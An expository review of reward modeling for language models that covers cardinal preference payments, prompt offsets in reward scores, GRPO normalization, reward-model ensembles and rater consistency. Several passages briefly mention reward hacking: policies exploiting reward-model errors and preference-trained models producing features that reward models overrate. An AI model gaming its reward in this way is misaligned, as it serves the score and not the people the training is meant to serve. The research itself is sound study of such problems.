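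The theorem doesn't establish how often knowing only the winners leads to the wrong policy, or how much worse that policy is. It also assumes noise-free labels, so it doesn't rule out learning the strength of preferences from inconsistent choices, as Bradley–Terry is meant to do. The spelling and medical examples give reason to doubt that this works, but they aren't a proof.

Zhao and colleagues credit a 2023 paper with showing that, for at least one pretrained model, comparisons can't identify the best policy. They extend the result to every pretrained model and show that the loss can be large, even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons. They treat prompts as voters and the model's strategies as candidates. A strategy that loses narrowly on many prompts may still be the best one overall.

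Checking one's work is a plausible example. Suppose it makes nine answers in ten worse by 0.1 each, because they are longer, and makes the tenth better by 10, because it catches an error. The checked answers lose nine comparisons out of ten, but checking adds 9.1 in total value. Zhao and colleagues looked for a bias against checking using 50 reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, only one of which backtracked to reconsider earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs. That preference is reasonable when both answers are correct, but it does harm when training generalizes it to problems where backtracking would have caught a mistake.

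### One unit for all prompts

Whitfill and Slocum also work out how much information about scores would be enough. They assume that the developer can rank all policies consistently, that small changes in a policy don't cause jumps in the ranking, and that mixing two policies with the same third policy never reverses their order. It follows that there is a score $r$ such that the developer always prefers the policy with the higher total

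$$U(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

The assumption about mixing excludes a developer who would tolerate one dangerous answer but not two, because this formula adds up the harm from each prompt.

Their uniqueness theorem states which other scores would rank policies in the same way. Scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ represent the same preferences exactly when

$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0$$

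The unit $a$ has to be the same for every prompt, but each prompt can have its own offset $b(x)$.

To see why, let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the totals under the two scores. If they rank policies identically, then $U_1=f(U_2)$ for some increasing function $f$. Take two policies whose totals under $r_2$ are $s$ and $t$, and build a third that follows the first policy with probability $\lambda$ and the second otherwise. Both totals for the mixed policy are weighted averages, so $f(\lambda s+(1-\lambda)t)=\lambda f(s)+(1-\lambda)f(t)$. Only a straight line has this property, so $U_1=aU_2+b$. The total of $r_1-ar_2$ is therefore the same for every policy. Switching a policy's response to one prompt can't change that total, so $r_1-ar_2$ must have the same value for all responses to the prompt, and that value is the offset.

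Suppose policy A leads by 5 points on one prompt and policy B leads by 2 points on another, so that A is ahead by 3 overall. Adding 100 to every score for the first prompt leaves A ahead by 3. Dividing every score for that prompt by 10 cuts A's lead there to 0.5, and B is now ahead by 1.5. Yet the division preserves the order of the responses to each prompt, and even the ratios between their gaps. An interval scale for each prompt is therefore not enough. The scales also need to share a unit. (The offsets drop out when ranking policies, but they matter when developers use scores to select data.)

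The unit of a Bradley–Terry score depends on how noisy the ratings are, so it can differ between kinds of prompt. If raters' judgments of coding answers are half as noisy as their judgments of poems, the same difference in value produces a gap twice as large for code, and training will favor code over poetry. Equal gaps mean equal differences in value across prompts only if a given difference is equally easy to recognize on every kind of prompt.

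### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters directly, in money. They showed a labeler two responses and asked for the most the labeler would happily pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. At any higher price, the labeler should prefer to keep the money. Economists have long used such questions about willingness to pay to value goods that have no market price. The answers become targets for a squared-error loss, in which $w$ is the stated payment for moving from $y$ to $y'$:

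$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2$$

Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximizing the resulting score always selects the developer's favorite feasible policy if the payments are accurate and cover every prompt and response. They prefer money to ordinary rating scales because \$5 is worth five times as much as \$1, which need not be true of ratings of 5 and 1.

Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgments on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an older Anthropic dataset. They hired five labelers, some undergraduates and others freelancers who had done similar work, and paid them about \$15 an hour. The labelers reported that naming a payment added 6–10% to the time per pair. For some judgments, instead of naming a payment, the labelers assigned a reference improvement the value 1 and rated other improvements relative to it. Whitfill and Slocum then divided each labeler's values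 by their standard deviation to put all five labelers on a similar scale.

One of the highest values, 6.34, was for preferring a list of common data structures to a response that read only "#NAME?", which was probably an answer mangled by a spreadsheet. Preferring a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" got 0.13. These judgments are sensible, but the pairs are only illustrations.

The distribution of payments has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This result is hard to interpret because the model's logistic noise describes repeated judgments of one pair. Payments for thousands of different pairs also vary because some improvements are larger than others, so their overall distribution could have almost any shape even if Bradley–Terry were correct.

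The other check tested how well two models predicted payments that neither had seen. The model trained on payments had a mean squared error 56% lower than the model trained only on winners, so the payments contain consistent information that the winners don't. That information might be about value or about how these five people use the scale.

### Three experiments

The experiments use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ as the response's score and applies the usual logistic loss. The cardinal version, CDPO, uses the same score but fits the gaps between scores to the payments.

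In the first experiment, labelers judged two policies that differed on only three prompts. They chose a response and named a payment for each prompt, then said which policy they preferred overall. Each training method could adjust only the mix of the two policies. In this setting, DPO favors the policy chosen on more prompts, while CDPO favors the one with the larger total payment. CDPO's choice matched the labeler's overall preference in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

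The methods disagreed in 48 of those cases, where CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because either policy counts as correct if the labeler has no overall preference. That seems to have happened in 12 of the 48 cases, leaving 32 where only CDPO was right and 4 where only DPO was.

This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because it tests whether payments for single responses add up to a preference between policies. But the same person supplied both, and may have remembered the payments or added them up before giving an overall answer. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the size of the advantage is less certain.

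The second experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model supplied the "true" value of each response in UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. CDPO used the exact difference in value for each pair, while DPO used only which response won. The policy trained with CDPO earned a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO policy did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large differences in value. The experiment shows how useful the strength of preferences would be if developers could measure it without error, on the same scale they later use to grade the policy, but real payments measure it much less accurately.

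For the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, on the real payments. The first five rows of the table show how often the trained model's implied score put the better of two unseen responses first:

| Measure | DPO (%) | CDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
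| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

The pattern fits the theory. CDPO gets about as many pairs right as DPO but more of the important ones, and it gives up accuracy on style to do so. The absolute figures are still poor. Guessing would get 50% of all pairs right. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, CDPO's win rate is only 6%, although that is 55% higher than DPO's.

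The results also depend heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, CDPO ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and DPO 50%. With $\beta=0.25$, both ranked 34% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for this experiment. The two methods scored within half a point of each other on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Is money a good unit?

The payments were hypothetical, and people may name larger sums when they don't have to pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly. Their uniqueness theorem also implies that if everyone overstated every payment by the same factor, only the unit would change. Uneven exaggeration would do more harm, for example if labelers named an inflated sum for avoiding dangerous medical advice but an honest one for better formatting.

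Each dollar also has to be worth the same to a labeler, whatever the price. Whitfill and Slocum assume this throughout. It is a reasonable approximation for small sums, but less so for an error that could kill someone, because a labeler's budget limits the price they can give.

The assumption is much less plausible when comparing different people. A payment of \$5 is a larger sacrifice for a student than for a surgeon, so equal payments needn't mean equally strong preferences. Dividing by each labeler's standard deviation is meant to correct for this. Whitfill and Slocum justify it on the grounds that multiplying all scores by a constant makes no difference, but their theorem allows only one constant for all prompts. Only one labeler judged each pair in the training data, so dividing by five different standard deviations rescales different prompts by different amounts. This is correct if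 a labeler's payments were larger because money mattered less to that person, but wrong if that person happened to judge more important prompts.

The paper avoids part of this difficulty by assuming only one preference to satisfy, the developer's. Under that assumption, differences between labelers are errors in measuring what the developer wants. But labelers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged, and the method doesn't show whose answers were closer to the developer's. A company that wants to serve a whole population would also have to decide how much each person's payments should count.

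Payments for the same prompt should at least be consistent. If a labeler would pay \$3 to move from response C to B and \$2 to move from B to A, the move from C to A should be worth \$5. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models that state preferences in dollars, and also checks whether their prices for single items match their prices for exchanges. According to its title, the models' answers are not consistent. A model can rank items coherently and still give dollar amounts that don't add up. Whitfill and Slocum don't report such a test for their labelers, and there seems to be no replication with other labelers.

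### When choice frequencies show strength

Choice frequencies carry information about strength of preference under some conditions. Raters have to be less consistent when less is at stake. The relationship between stakes and consistency has to be the same for every kind of prompt and depend on differences in value rather than ratios. Developers also need to know the form of this relationship or have enough overlapping comparisons to estimate it. Zhao and colleagues accept that RLHF can find the best policy if all these conditions hold and the curve is logistic. They doubt that the conditions hold for reasoning tasks, and note that the assumptions about noise are mostly impossible to verify.

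Some evidence suggests that people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones for testing. But the sample is small, and the result shows only that consistency goes with the strength of preference participants reported.

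Noise can even hide which response is better on average. If a rater's impressions usually favor A by a little but occasionally favor B by a lot, the rater will mostly choose A even though B has the higher average. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state in *Time will tell* that, in general, choices alone reveal nothing about preferences without an assumption about the distribution of noise. They show that response times can replace that assumption if the times meet a fairly simple condition, which standard models of choice satisfy.

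People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, but some raters are always fast and some prompts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one rater. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. On simulated data, this method needed 61–83% as many comparisons to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The language-model experiments used agreement between raters instead of response times. Agreement is a doubtful sign of a strong preference, however, because almost everyone would also agree about the spelling error.

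Kaufmann and colleagues also propose evaluating predicted gaps separately from predicted winners, by correlating the true and predicted sizes of the gaps and ignoring which response is ahead. This requires knowing the true values, which real preference datasets generally don't contain.

Raters could instead say which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking whether A's advantage over B is larger than C's over D, where the two pairs can be responses to different prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a rater would only have to say that correcting the medical advice matters more than correcting the spelling, without putting a price on either. With enough such answers, developers could place gaps from different prompts on one scale, which ordinary comparisons don't allow.

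No one has tested the idea in this form with human raters. Chittepu and colleagues took their labels from scores that language models had given to responses and, in a further experiment, from a language model acting as the rater. Their results do show that a method can be better at predicting winners but worse at measuring gaps. The variant that predicted winners best, by about 8 percentage points over the nearest existing method, ordered the gaps by size about as well as their other variant, but its gaps were much less closely proportional to the differences in the original scores.

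## Can scores be compared between prompts and between reward models?

Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. No number of these comparisons can determine this constant, called the prompt offset, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose a developer has three responses to a coding question and three to a request for a poem, and wants to keep the best three of the six as training data.

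| Response | Original score | After adding 2 to the poems |
|---|---|---|
| Code A | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Code B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Code C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Poem A | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Poem B | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Poem C | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Selecting by the original scores gives two coding answers and one poem, while selecting by the adjusted scores gives two poems and one coding answer, even though both sets of scores rank the responses to each prompt identically and fit the raters' choices equally well. A fixed cutoff also gives different results. With a cutoff of 1.8, three responses pass on the original scores and five on the adjusted ones.

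The offset makes no difference when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt. It also cancels when two policies answer the same prompts, because both averages shift by the same amount. But if one policy answers mostly coding questions and another mostly requests for poems, the offsets can decide which has the higher average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, gave five language models different mixes of prompts in twenty random assignments. The ranking by average score differed from the ranking on all prompts in 0 to 12 of the twenty assignments, depending on the reward model.

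Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that offsets can also matter in training that scores each step in a chain of reasoning. The context for the third step includes the first two steps, which the policy chose, so adding a constant to every score in that context changes the reward for choosing those two steps.

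### Are the offsets arbitrary in practice?

Any offsets are mathematically possible, but a reward model computes all its scores with the same weights. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the average score for a prompt follows a pattern. Five language models each answered 4,000 prompts 32 times. The researchers averaged a reward model's scores for each prompt and language model, then trained a linear model to predict these averages from a numerical summary of the prompt alone. On unseen prompts, the predictions explained 46–59% of the variance for one reward model. They explained less within a single category, for example 19–34% for math.

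Arbitrary offsets between prompts would have made their scores impossible to compare. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tentatively suggest that a network may generalize best by using one scale for all prompts, because preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few responses each. Scores may also be comparable because some responses, such as refusals, score low whatever the prompt.

A predictable offset between prompts can still be misleading. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2's validation data at the median length. All 17 reward models and AI judges in this test gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two halves.

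### Selecting data across prompts

Poolwise is a procedure for testing whether scores are good enough to filter a dataset. It takes a pool of responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, usually 30%, and reports their average human rating. It separately reports how often the better of two responses to the same prompt gets the higher score.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to find out whether training can improve the offsets. Their data came from HelpSteer, the 2023 forerunner of HelpSteer2, in which one person rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained reward models on groups of four responses to the same prompt. If $r_j$ is the score of response $j$, $h_j$ its rating and $e_j=r_j-h_j$ the error, the usual squared-error loss splits into two parts:

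$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} e_j^2=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

The first part concerns only the gaps between the four scores, and the second compares the prompt's average score with its average rating. One version of the reward model trained on the whole loss. Another used a permuted average in the second part, so that each prompt got the average rating of some other prompt. The last version omitted the second part, which left the offsets free, as in Bradley–Terry training. The versions otherwise shared the same starting model, data and settings, and the researchers trained each one five times. They then tested them on four responses to each of 1,123 new prompts:

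| Model size (parameters) | Prompt averages in training | Mean rating of selected responses | Accuracy within prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 3.234 | 74.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 3.226 | 76.1 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4 |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 3.175 | 73.7 |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 3.202 | 74.2 |

At both sizes, the version without prompt averages was the most accurate within prompts but selected worse data than the version with correct averages. A developer choosing between them with a within-prompt benchmark like RewardBench would have picked the wrong one for filtering. Random selection would give a mean rating of 2.85, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.81. The larger model achieved 52% of this possible improvement with correct averages and 39% without prompt averages. The difference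 in mean rating, 0.12 points at the larger size, favored correct averages in all five training runs. Within-prompt accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training did worse still in a related experiment. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on pairs from HelpSteer2 and used them to select responses from HelpSteer's validation data. The responses selected by the Bradley–Terry model had a mean rating of 3.04, compared with 3.22 for those selected by a model trained by regression on the full ratings. The regression model's advantage may come partly from the extra detail in the ratings, since the Bradley–Terry model learned only which response in each pair won.

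### What subtracting the prompt mean removes

If free offsets were only a nuisance, removing them should improve a filter, or at least not make it worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with six widely used reward models of 7–8 billion parameters, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. Two small language models wrote twelve reference responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts. For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the average reference score from every score, which they call centering, and again kept the top 30%.

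Centering lowered the mean rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points on the 0 to 4 scale. The drop was largest for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, where centering replaced half of the selected responses. The new ones had a mean rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced. Centering did not change the order of responses to the same prompt, so the whole drop came from selecting responses to different prompts.

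The offsets that comparison training leaves free therefore carried usable information in these models. A prompt's reference average includes an arbitrary constant, but it also reflects how well language models tend to answer that prompt, and about a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings lies between prompts. After centering, a mediocre answer to a prompt that the reference models answer badly can displace a good answer to one they answer well. Centering led each reward model to select 28 to 91 more responses from the worst-answered third of prompts, out of 454.

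The loss also appeared on other measures of quality. On IFEval, a test of whether responses follow checkable instructions, centering lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, it lowered the amount of key content in the selected summaries for five of the six models, though not always by a clear margin. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected lower-rated HelpSteer responses after centering.

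Raw scores are still far from a common scale. Differences between prompts accounted for 45–65% of the variation in the models' HelpSteer scores, about twice their share in the human ratings. A cutoff that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26–35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46–60% in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect a real difference in quality, since the two datasets contain responses from different language models, but a developer can't assume that a cutoff carries over to new data.

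It is also unclear how much the better selection helps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one language model on data filtered with raw scores and another on data filtered with centered scores, and found no difference between the results. But neither model clearly beat its starting model, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference.

Scores can also be informative across prompts but poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the top-scoring response to each prompt achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice, partly because GPT-5 gave only about twenty different scores, so two-thirds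 of the pairs tied. In a separate test on pairs, asking which response was better achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% for scoring each response separately.

### How training rescales each prompt

Many developers now train policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that normalizes the scores for each prompt. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to a prompt. As Vojnovic and Yun (2025) set out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, the method turns their scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ into advantages:

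$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the group's mean score removes the prompt offset without harm, because training compares responses to the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the unit, so in a group of two, the higher-scoring response gets +1 and the other gets −1, however far apart their scores are.

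Suppose correcting dangerous medical advice is worth 5 points and correcting a spelling error is worth 0.1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so in groups of two it gives both corrections the same advantage. By Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem, dividing each prompt's scores by a different number can change which policy is best. Even perfectly measured payments could not be compared between prompts after this division.

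Dividing by the spread of scores can help if the reward model's unit already varies between prompts. If gaps for code are twice as large as gaps for poems only because raters judge code more consistently, the division removes that distortion. But it also treats the typical spread of responses as equally valuable for every prompt, which is a strong assumption.

The effect is easiest to calculate when a program marks each answer as right (1) or wrong (0). *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the example of a group with seven answers of one kind and one of the other. If seven are right, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and each right answer gets +0.38. In an evenly split group, every advantage is +1 or −1. Dividing by the standard deviation about triples the advantages in the lopsided group and doubles them in the even one.

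*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the result for large groups. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, GRPO weights an improvement in $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. In effect, training maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate. Raising success on one prompt from 89% to 99% counts about 2.4 times as much as raising it from 50% to 60% on another. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread, so it maximizes the average success rate.

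*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyzes how losing the unit can even train a model to give wrong probabilities. For example, suppose a policy makes two forecasts, 88% and 92%, for an event with a 90% chance of happening, and each forecast loses points equal to its squared error. The 92% forecast scores 0.008 higher if the event happens, and the 88% forecast scores 0.072 higher if it doesn't. Their average scores are equal, since 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1 × 0.072, as they should be for forecasts equally far from the true probability. GRPO rescales the two scores to +1 and −1 whether or not the event happens, so the 92% forecast, which scores higher nine times in ten, gets a higher average and training pushes the policy towards overconfidence.

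Scores can also be normalized as percentiles. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each response's score with the share of reference responses to the same prompt that the reward model scores lower. The new scores run from 0 to 1 for every prompt and don't depend on the reward model's original zero or unit. The researchers report that training on them improved win rates and reduced exploitation of the reward model's errors. But a response at the 90th percentile may be far better than the median response for one prompt and barely better than the median for another.

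### Adding scores from different reward models

Developers sometimes average the scores from several reward models or AI judges, hoping that the errors cancel. The raw scores are rarely suitable for averaging, because each reward model has its own zero and unit.

Suppose a regression model gives two responses 3.5 and 2.5, and a Bradley–Terry model gives them −8 and −5. The totals are −4.5 and −2.5, so the second response has the higher total. Now suppose the regression model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the Bradley–Terry model's have one of 6. If each model's scores are divided by its standard deviation before they are added, the first response has the higher total, because the regression model scores it 1.25 higher than the second and the Bradley–Terry model scores it only 0.5 lower.

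Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, begin with this kind of adjustment. They subtract a constant from each judge's scores and divide by another, estimating the constants on data that they don't use for training or testing. But equal standard deviations don't guarantee equal units, because one model's scores may vary more due to noise, not greater sensitivity to quality. Converting scores to ranks doesn't solve the problem either, since ranks don't show the size of the gaps between scores. Afrin and Shihab argue that if the raw scores don't form an interval scale, developers have to map each model's scores to a common target. One method is isotonic calibration, which fits an increasing curve. For example, if human raters give an average mark of 3.1 to responses that a model scores around −5, the curve maps −5 to 3.1.

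One curve for each model still leaves its prompt offsets in place. Afrin and Shihab write the calibrated score from judge $j$ as

$$r_j(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_j(x)+e_j(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is the judge's offset for the prompt and $e_j$ is an error that varies between responses. The offsets cancel when choosing between responses to one prompt, but not when filtering a dataset. A shared scale also doesn't settle how much weight each model should get if they measure different goals, such as helpfulness and safety.

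Agreement between the models is weak evidence that their scores are right. If five judges have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the variance of the error by only 40%, about as much as averaging 1.7 independent judges would. Afrin and Shihab prove that we can't detect an error all the judges share from their scores alone. If every judge overrates long responses by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would if long responses were better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers.

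### Calibrating scores to Chatbot Arena

The method in *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses public votes on Chatbot Arena as the outside evidence. The researchers noticed that reward models overrate the responses of certain language models. For example, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO sometimes scored higher than models ranked well above it on Arena. The overrated models had all gone through preference training, which may have taught them to produce features that reward models score highly.

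CHARM adds the same offset, $\Delta$, to the score of every response from an overrated model. This offset makes the model's average predicted win rate against a reference model match the win rate implied by their Arena ratings. If the reward model predicts a 75% win rate on every prompt and the Arena ratings imply 40%, the model's score minus the reference model's score has to fall from 1.10 to −0.41, so $\Delta$ is −1.50.

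Zhu and colleagues did this for responses by Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini to 20,000 instructions. They used the adjusted scores to decide which response won each pair, then trained the reward model further on those pairs. For the reward model with the largest mismatch, a version of Skywork-Reward, accuracy on the chat part of the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on pairs labeled with the unadjusted scores raised it only to 68.9%, so the offset accounts for nearly all of the gain. The reward model with the smallest mismatch did not improve overall.

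The method gives the two language models' scores a common reference point only on average. If the overrated model really writes better stories and worse code than the other, one offset can't be right for both tasks. CHARM adjusts comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine the prompt offsets.

### Training for a shared scale

Other researchers try to build a reward model whose scores have a common meaning from the start. *REWARDVERSE* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on video generation, uses the term "scalar drift" for scores that bunch together or shift when the prompt or context changes. Its reward model first writes scoring criteria for each request, without seeing the video, and then scores the video against them. Training also matches the gap between two videos' scores to the gap between their human ratings. Because this calibration uses only differences,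 it ties the unit of the scores to the human scale but not their zero point.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on judgments of single responses, which can determine both. The data come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model classified each user's next message by how satisfied the user seemed with the previous response. Discarding neutral messages left 186,000 examples on four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The researchers trained the reward model by ordinal regression, but its score is the expected level, which assumes equal steps between levels.

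To test whether scores can be compared between prompts, Peng and colleagues took 948 new examples and checked how often a response that got positive feedback scored higher than a response to a different prompt that got negative feedback. WildReward did much better than reward models trained with Bradley–Terry. But the test labels came from the same website and nearly the same labeling process as WildReward's training data, which gave it an advantage.

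User satisfaction can also be a poor guide to quality. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request, so the researchers corrected about 572 such labels. In the smaller of their two models, the corrections raised accuracy on prompts a chatbot should refuse from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered accuracy on harmless prompts it should answer from 97.0% to 72.0%.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included the larger WildReward model in their filtering test on HelpSteer, whose ratings come from paid annotators. The responses it selected had a mean rating of 3.24, compared with 3.20 to 3.33 for the six other reward models. Training for comparability gave it no visible advantage in this test, perhaps because it had learned to predict chatbot users' satisfaction rather than annotators' ratings.

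## Are ratings steady, and do they mean the same in different populations?

Calibrating a reward model to human ratings makes its scores at most as meaningful as those ratings. If a rater gives the same response 80 points one day and 40 the next, the ratings are an unreliable measure of its quality. Even steady ratings can mislead if the raters understand the question differently from the people whose preferences a developer wants to know.

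### Ratings without preferences

People often answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated on several political issues. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters judging model responses also give answers without having an opinion. They call these answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from three other types of answer.

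A constructed preference is a judgment the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments from 1971, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. If raters treat model responses the same way, a developer who asks for scores may get a different ranking from one who asks for choices. A measurement artifact occurs when the task fails, for example because the rater doesn't read the response or misunderstands the scale. A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if the rater hasn't reached a firm view. Each row below is an example from PRISM in which one person scored the same response more than once on a scale from 1 to 100.

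| Type | What the rater scored | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | A response that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

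Ghafouri and colleagues recommend treating each type differently. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where raters construct their preferences, and fix the task where it produces artifacts. They consider only genuine preferences ready to be pooled or used to personalize a model.

### How often do raters contradict themselves?

The evidence comes from two datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people conversed with language models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score but didn't show it to the rater. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The scale included a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and one about trafficking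 children as an example of 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 candidate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Both figures include differences that a careful rater might intend. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same response. The 673 observations in PluriHarms cover just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered the two prompts unequally harmful in four of the seven. One of these pairs consists of a question about how a school records students' grades and a question about what personal details it keeps about them. On those four pairs, raters gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score 106 times,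 as the researchers expected, but the 35.7% counts these cases as inconsistent. A stricter count found 78 inconsistent cases, or 11.6%. It includes only differences of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between unequal ones.

An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, about 55%, from a pool of 43,933 pairs. But PRISM's raters scored up to four responses to each prompt, so a pool that large probably contains many pairs of different responses, which can deserve different scores.

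In the 44 clearest contradictions in PRISM, a rater gave the same response to the same prompt from the same language model scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Forty-four cases are a small basis for a general account of raters. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could imagine someone having a preference about the content. They could not for greetings and thanks, and they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. Because they examined only contradictions, the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

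A rater's scores can change without changing how the responses compare. If a rater in a bad mood takes 30 points off every response, the order of the responses stays the same, and so does a Bradley–Terry model trained on that order. In PRISM, raters scored several responses together, so the same greeting might also get a lower score when it appears beside a warmer one.

Studies that gave raters the same comparisons again found mixed results. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants made the same choice only 68% of the time. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were much steadier. When they saw the same pairs again after a delay, in reverse order, their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But they were judging how similar two responses were, which may be easier than deciding which is better.

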